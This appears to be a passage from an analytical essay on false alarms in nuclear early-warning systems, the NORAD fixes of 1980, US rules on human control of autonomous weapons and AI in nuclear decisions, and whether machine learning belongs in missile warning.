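| Check the other sensors | 1/100,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| Send bomber crews to their aircraft | 1/100 | 1% | 10,000 |
| Fire an interceptor at the missile | 1/10 | 9% | 100,000 |
| Launch nuclear missiles before impact | 100 | 99% | 100 million |

After one alarm from the hypothetical sensor with 99% detection and 0.1% false alarms, the probability of an attack is 0.1%, which justifies only the checks. A second, independent alarm raises the probability to 50%, which is high enough to justify alerting the crews and firing an interceptor but far too low to justify retaliation.

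The ratio for nuclear retaliation is so high because a launch does not stop the warheads already in flight or save the people they would kill. A government that waits loses the missiles that the attack destroys in their silos, and perhaps its ability to order retaliation at all. If its submarines could still retaliate, that loss is small compared with starting a nuclear war by mistake.

Firing an interceptor at empty space wastes it, and another country might misread the launch, but firing one at an aircraft can kill the people on board. In March 2003, Patriot software labelled a British Tornado as a missile, so the crew applied the weaker standard of proof for missiles to an aircraft with two men in it. The threshold for firing therefore has to allow for the chance that the label is wrong.

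Under the 1980 rule, Strategic Air Command (SAC) had to ready its bombers on any indication of attack, even if the probability of an attack was much lower than the table's 1%. Anyone who agrees with Hart and Goldwater that this was prudent must think a needless alert does very little harm, which is easier to believe if the adversary isn't watching.

A rule that specifies only a probability would be hard to apply, because nobody knows the base rate of a nuclear attack. The rule can also specify the kind of evidence required, such as a radar track for any step beyond alerting crews. It needs a default for when time runs out before the evidence arrives, and the sensible one is usually to go ahead if officers can reverse the step and to hold otherwise.

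Hart and Goldwater also wanted one command to judge whether the country was under attack and another to manage the response. The two tasks involve different considerations, and both would come at a time of "incredible tension and pressure". The senators admitted that the question had received little formal study. The separation was incomplete in 2011. Under SI 534-16, Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, takes over the assessment of a missile attack if the responsible command can't provide one. A backup is necessary, but this one gives both tasks to the same headquarters when the system is already damaged.

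### Releasing and withdrawing a regional warning

SI 534-16 sets out three safeguards against false reports. In the extracts Hayes quotes, all three apply to the units that issue regional warnings, so the extracts do not show how the strategic system handles the same errors.

Two-action release can mean just pressing the release button twice. Hayes distinguishes this from the two-person rule, under which two people must agree. One operator can press twice, so the procedure guards against a slip of the hand but not a mistaken belief. An operator who thinks a glint is a missile will press the button again. Site commanders may drop the second action in a crisis. This probably saves a second or two, but it removes the protection when tired and frightened operators are most likely to slip.

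The second safeguard is to withdraw a false report by sending a cancellation message and reopening the voice conference. The withdrawal may not reach everyone at once. Participants may leave the conference for more urgent work, and under the instruction, units should expect no answer from some users during real events. If a participant does not respond, the unit announces "Nothing Heard", carries on, and normally tries another line. The Missile Warning Center also checks each report, so a correction can come from outside the crew that made the mistake. Cancellation works well for soldiers who have taken shelter, but it can't help if someone has already fired.

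If a fault keeps producing false reports, the unit must stop them, if necessary by disabling its own dissemination system until someone fixes the fault. A shutdown replaces a risk of false alarms with a risk of misses, so users need to know about it. Silence from a disconnected unit has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it is not evidence that there is no threat. A unit must report any change in its capability that lasts, or is likely to last, more than two minutes, along with the cause and the expected time of repair. The Missile Warning Center then passes the overall status to the affected region.

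### The repairs of 1980

The false alarms of June 1980 led to changes in how NORAD sent its results to other command posts. The old test message had zeros for missile counts. In common binary codes for digits, 0 and 2 differ by a single bit, so a very small fault could turn the message into a report of an attack. The new one gave only the status of the communications system and had no missile count to corrupt.

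NORAD also added programs that traced each message through its preparation and checked that the output matched the input, using methods that included a cyclic redundancy check. In this check, the sending computer treats the message as a string of bits, divides it by a fixed pattern and attaches the remainder. The receiver repeats the division, and a different remainder means the message changed on the way. The check will miss an error if the computer calculates the remainder after a faulty chip has altered the count, because the remainder will match the altered message. Hart and Goldwater list the new check as "end-to-end", which is the right design for this fault.

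A new display showed NORAD's staff what their computers were sending to everyone else, and an alarm sounded whenever a message with real missile numbers went out. SAC began comparing NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds, which Hart and Goldwater described as an interim change.

NORAD also got the separate test computer it had previously failed to get funding for. Approvals that normally took 12 to 18 months took less than two months. The computer began limited operation on 29 September 1980, at a site with no electrical connection to the live system. The facility addressed the cause of the November 1979 alarm, when test data had reached live displays.

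These were good repairs, because each removed a known way for a small fault to cause a large alarm. They did much less about errors in the initial detection. If a satellite system misidentifies sunlight as a launch, every later message can repeat the error, and SAC would find that NORAD's data and the direct feed agree.

### What the rules on human control require

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapon designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" when force is used. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, this phrase has no formal or agreed definition. American diplomats said in 2016 that the right level depends on the weapon's environment.

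The directive excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". On a plain reading, it covers a Patriot battery but not a warning satellite or the software that classifies its signals, even though that software could influence a far more destructive decision. Autonomous weapons normally need the approval of three senior officials before development and again before use. Weapons that defend a base or ship against sudden attack under an operator's supervision are exempt from this review, so a Patriot battery may be exempt too.

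The directive comes close to the principle of graded evidence for the weapons it does cover. Testing must meet a standard "consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement". Military services must also watch for changes in the operating environment that call for new tests, a reasonable precaution against distribution shift. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement as its commander intended must stop or request operator input. One Under Secretary oversees the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but the directive gives no figures. It also does not require calibrated confidence scores or confirmation by an independent sensor.

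The Pentagon should have updated the directive by now. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave it 90 days, until 3 September. Just Security described the update as pending in July, and there appears to be no public report that the Pentagon has issued it.

The memorandum is meant to speed up the adoption of AI. It requires systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and makes commanders accountable for lawful use. It defines reliability as performance "as required, without failure, under given conditions", but does not specify an error rate. Standard test methods were due within 120 days, by 3 October, but agencies may classify them. The public text does not mention nuclear weapons, although a classified annex may.

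NSPM-11 also rescinded President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 of October 2024 and its associated guidance. That guidance had barred agencies from using AI to remove a human from actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" arguably extended the rule beyond the launch order to include the warning that precedes it. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had made a similar commitment, and the United States, Britain and France had jointly made another that year. It is unclear how far the present administration considers itself bound by these 2022 commitments.

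In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This requirement applies after the president has decided, so it would permit a president to act on a warning that software alone had produced.

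The US–China statement of November 2024 has a similar gap. According to the American account of the meeting in Lima, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) describes this as an agreement to keep AI out of launch decisions, but the wording is weaker, because a leader who follows an AI system's recommendation can still claim to control the decision. The statement also has no means of verification.

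In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill with a stricter rule, which would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Weapons covered by the draft would need human supervision, a way to intervene, and records of how they selected targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would assign realistic testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon proposes to cut by two thirds. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses. If the repository covered warning software, it could be the most useful provision for estimating uncertainty, because it would supply the error counts that outsiders now lack.

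Congress had apparently not finished the bill by mid-November, when the law firm Greenberg Traurig reported on its status in *Defense Readout* (2026). Senator Jack Reed, who co-wrote the proposal behind the draft's AI sections, is in line to chair the committee from January 2027, so the idea will probably return if Congress drops it from this bill.

| Public text | Error rates | Calibration | Independent confirmation | Human role |
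|---|---|---|---|---|
| SI 534-16 (2011) | Performance measures redacted | Not mentioned in the released extracts | Infrared and radar for strategic warning | Operators release reports and commanders assess them |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | An official is to oversee thresholds, none stated | No | No | "Appropriate levels" of judgment |
| Act for fiscal year 2025, AI policy statement | No | No | No | Positive human action to carry out a nuclear order |
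| US–China statement (2024) | No | No | No | Control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| NSPM-11 (2026) | Testing required, no rate stated | No | No | Commanders accountable |
| Senate draft (2026), as reported | Testing required, no rate reported | None reported | None reported | Supervision, and no AI decision to launch |

Of these, only the old warning instruction provides for independent confirmation, though classified rules may require more. An error rate that changes with every software update is poorly suited to a law or a diplomatic statement, but a law could require someone to measure the rate and tell the operator.

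A human decision reduces error only if the person has information that the machine did not use. Suppose an officer sees only the imaginary sensor's alarm and rejects one alarm in 20 on a hunch. She rejects real and false alarms in equal proportion, so the alarms she passes on are still right 0.1% of the time. If independent data let her accept 95% of real alarms but only 1% of false ones, the odds that an accepted alarm is real rise by a factor of 95, and the share that are right rises to 8.6%. The extra information can also be general knowledge. Petrov had no second sensor at first, but he knew that a first strike with five missiles made little sense.

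Written rules also need people to apply them. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office published a report for which it questioned officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 military AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps teach the principles had filled three of its 10 posts. The sample was small and some projects were at an early stage, but if nobody monitors a system's confidence scores, they can become miscalibrated without anyone noticing.

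### Machine learning in early warning

Supporters of AI in early warning expect it to recognise an attack faster and draw on more data than people can, which would give leaders more time to decide. Messmer, who accepts much of this argument, thinks the extra time could greatly reduce the risk of accidental escalation. Saltini and colleagues expect software that combines data from different sensors to produce fewer false positives.

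Software would probably save only a modest amount of time in the last half hour. In Marsh's rough 1985 timeline, evaluating the first satellite report and assessing the threat took a total of about a minute. Waiting for the second sensor took three to seven minutes, and software cannot make a missile rise above a radar's horizon sooner. A more sensitive classifier might detect a faint plume earlier. Intelligence about preparations hours or days before a launch could provide larger gains, but that evidence is also more ambiguous.

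Commanders may not use the time they gain from faster processing to check more carefully. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes American targeting doctrine revised in April 2026. The doctrine predicts that AI will shorten the time from sensor to shooter and "increase the tempo of operations", and that AI will come to initiate actions that humans now initiate, while humans monitor. The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Although the doctrine concerns conventional targeting, it shows that a military can use faster processing to act sooner rather than to allow more time for thought.

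The main objection is the lack of data. Messmer notes that little data exists from nuclear crises, which differ from peacetime, so a trained system could miss or misread the most important signals. She adds that operators may lack the time or information to challenge its output. In 2023 Peter Rautenbach argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, for similar reasons, keeping a human in the loop is not enough to make AI safe for nuclear weapons.

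Messmer partly overstates the contrast between neural networks and rule-based software. She writes that a network's decision cannot necessarily be replicated, but a trained classifier with fixed settings normally produces the same output for the same signal. Explaining the output is harder than reproducing it. Rule-based software can also be wrong in predictable ways. The systems that raised false alarms over the Moon in 1960 and sunlit clouds in 1983 did not use modern machine learning, so excluding it would preserve existing sources of error as well as existing safeguards.

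One compromise is to use machine learning only in an advisory role and keep the older software as a fallback. The learned model could label a track, move it up the queue or request a radar check, but it could not delete a track, and its output alone could not justify a drastic step. If the model failed, the crew would still have the older alarms. Running two versions of the software seems feasible, because the fixed ground stations for the infrared satellites could already run in parallel in 2011, with one in charge and the other as backup.

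This arrangement gives up part of the model's benefit, because operators would still see the false tracks it would have removed. A crew that relied on the model every day might also lose its skill with the fallback, and agreement between the two programs would be weak evidence if both analysed the same infrared data. Despite these drawbacks, the advisory role seems the best choice for strategic warning at present. It lets the service measure the model's errors on daily launches before anything depends on the model, and it limits the damage if a real attack looks unlike the training data. The case for giving the model more authority is stronger in regional warning, where launches are frequent enough to test it and a false alarm usually means some minutes in a shelter.

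### Waiting until an attack is proved

Better warning can reduce the danger of launching on a false alarm, but a policy of not launching on warning would remove most of it. Alan Phillips and Steven Starr proposed a rule called "retaliatory launch only after detonation". Under it, the government could still alert crews, disperse aircraft and move its leaders after a warning, but it would not fire a nuclear missile until a nuclear weapon had exploded. Bruce Blair urged the United States to stop relying on launch on warning and depend instead on forces and communications that could survive an attack.

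This rule checks whether explosions occur, which is more reliable than any classifier can be. When the predicted time of impact passes without explosions, officers know that the warning was false, as they did in June 1980 with 220 missiles that had supposedly landed. American satellites carry sensors that detect nuclear explosions, and SI 534-16 requires a separate assessment of every detonation. An explosion does not show who caused it, so a careful version of the rule would also require evidence of who attacked.

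The deterrence objection is that the promise to wait could encourage an attack. An adversary who believed it might expect to destroy about 400 American missiles in their silos, and perhaps to kill the leaders before they could respond. The survivors would also have worse information. Hart and Goldwater warned that submarine-launched missiles could destroy much of the network of ground-based sensors and command posts, leaving the country to depend mainly on aircraft that had taken off in time. Strategic Command requires some warning equipment to work through all phases of a nuclear war, with "predictable and graceful performance degradation", but nobody has been able to test that under attack.

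Defenders of waiting reply that an attacker would still face the submarines at sea, and could not be sure that the promise would hold. The disagreement is over whether waiting would reduce the risk of accidental war by more than it raised the risk of deliberate attack. In the rough model of accidental war, a 1% chance of launching on a serious false alarm in a crisis gives a yearly risk of 0.05%. If waiting removed all of that risk, it would make nuclear war less likely as long as it raised the yearly probability of a deliberate attack by less than 0.05 percentage points, or one additional attack in 2,000 years. No evidence can measure a change that small. The answer depends on a judgment about people rather than sensors, namely how much the silo missiles would affect an attacker's decision.

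The case for waiting looks stronger for the United States, because its submarines could retaliate without the silo missiles. In 2013 guidance, the US government directed the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of launch under attack in its plans while keeping the ability to do it. The objection to waiting is stronger for a country whose submarines are few or easy to find, since it might see a promise to wait as inviting a first strike.
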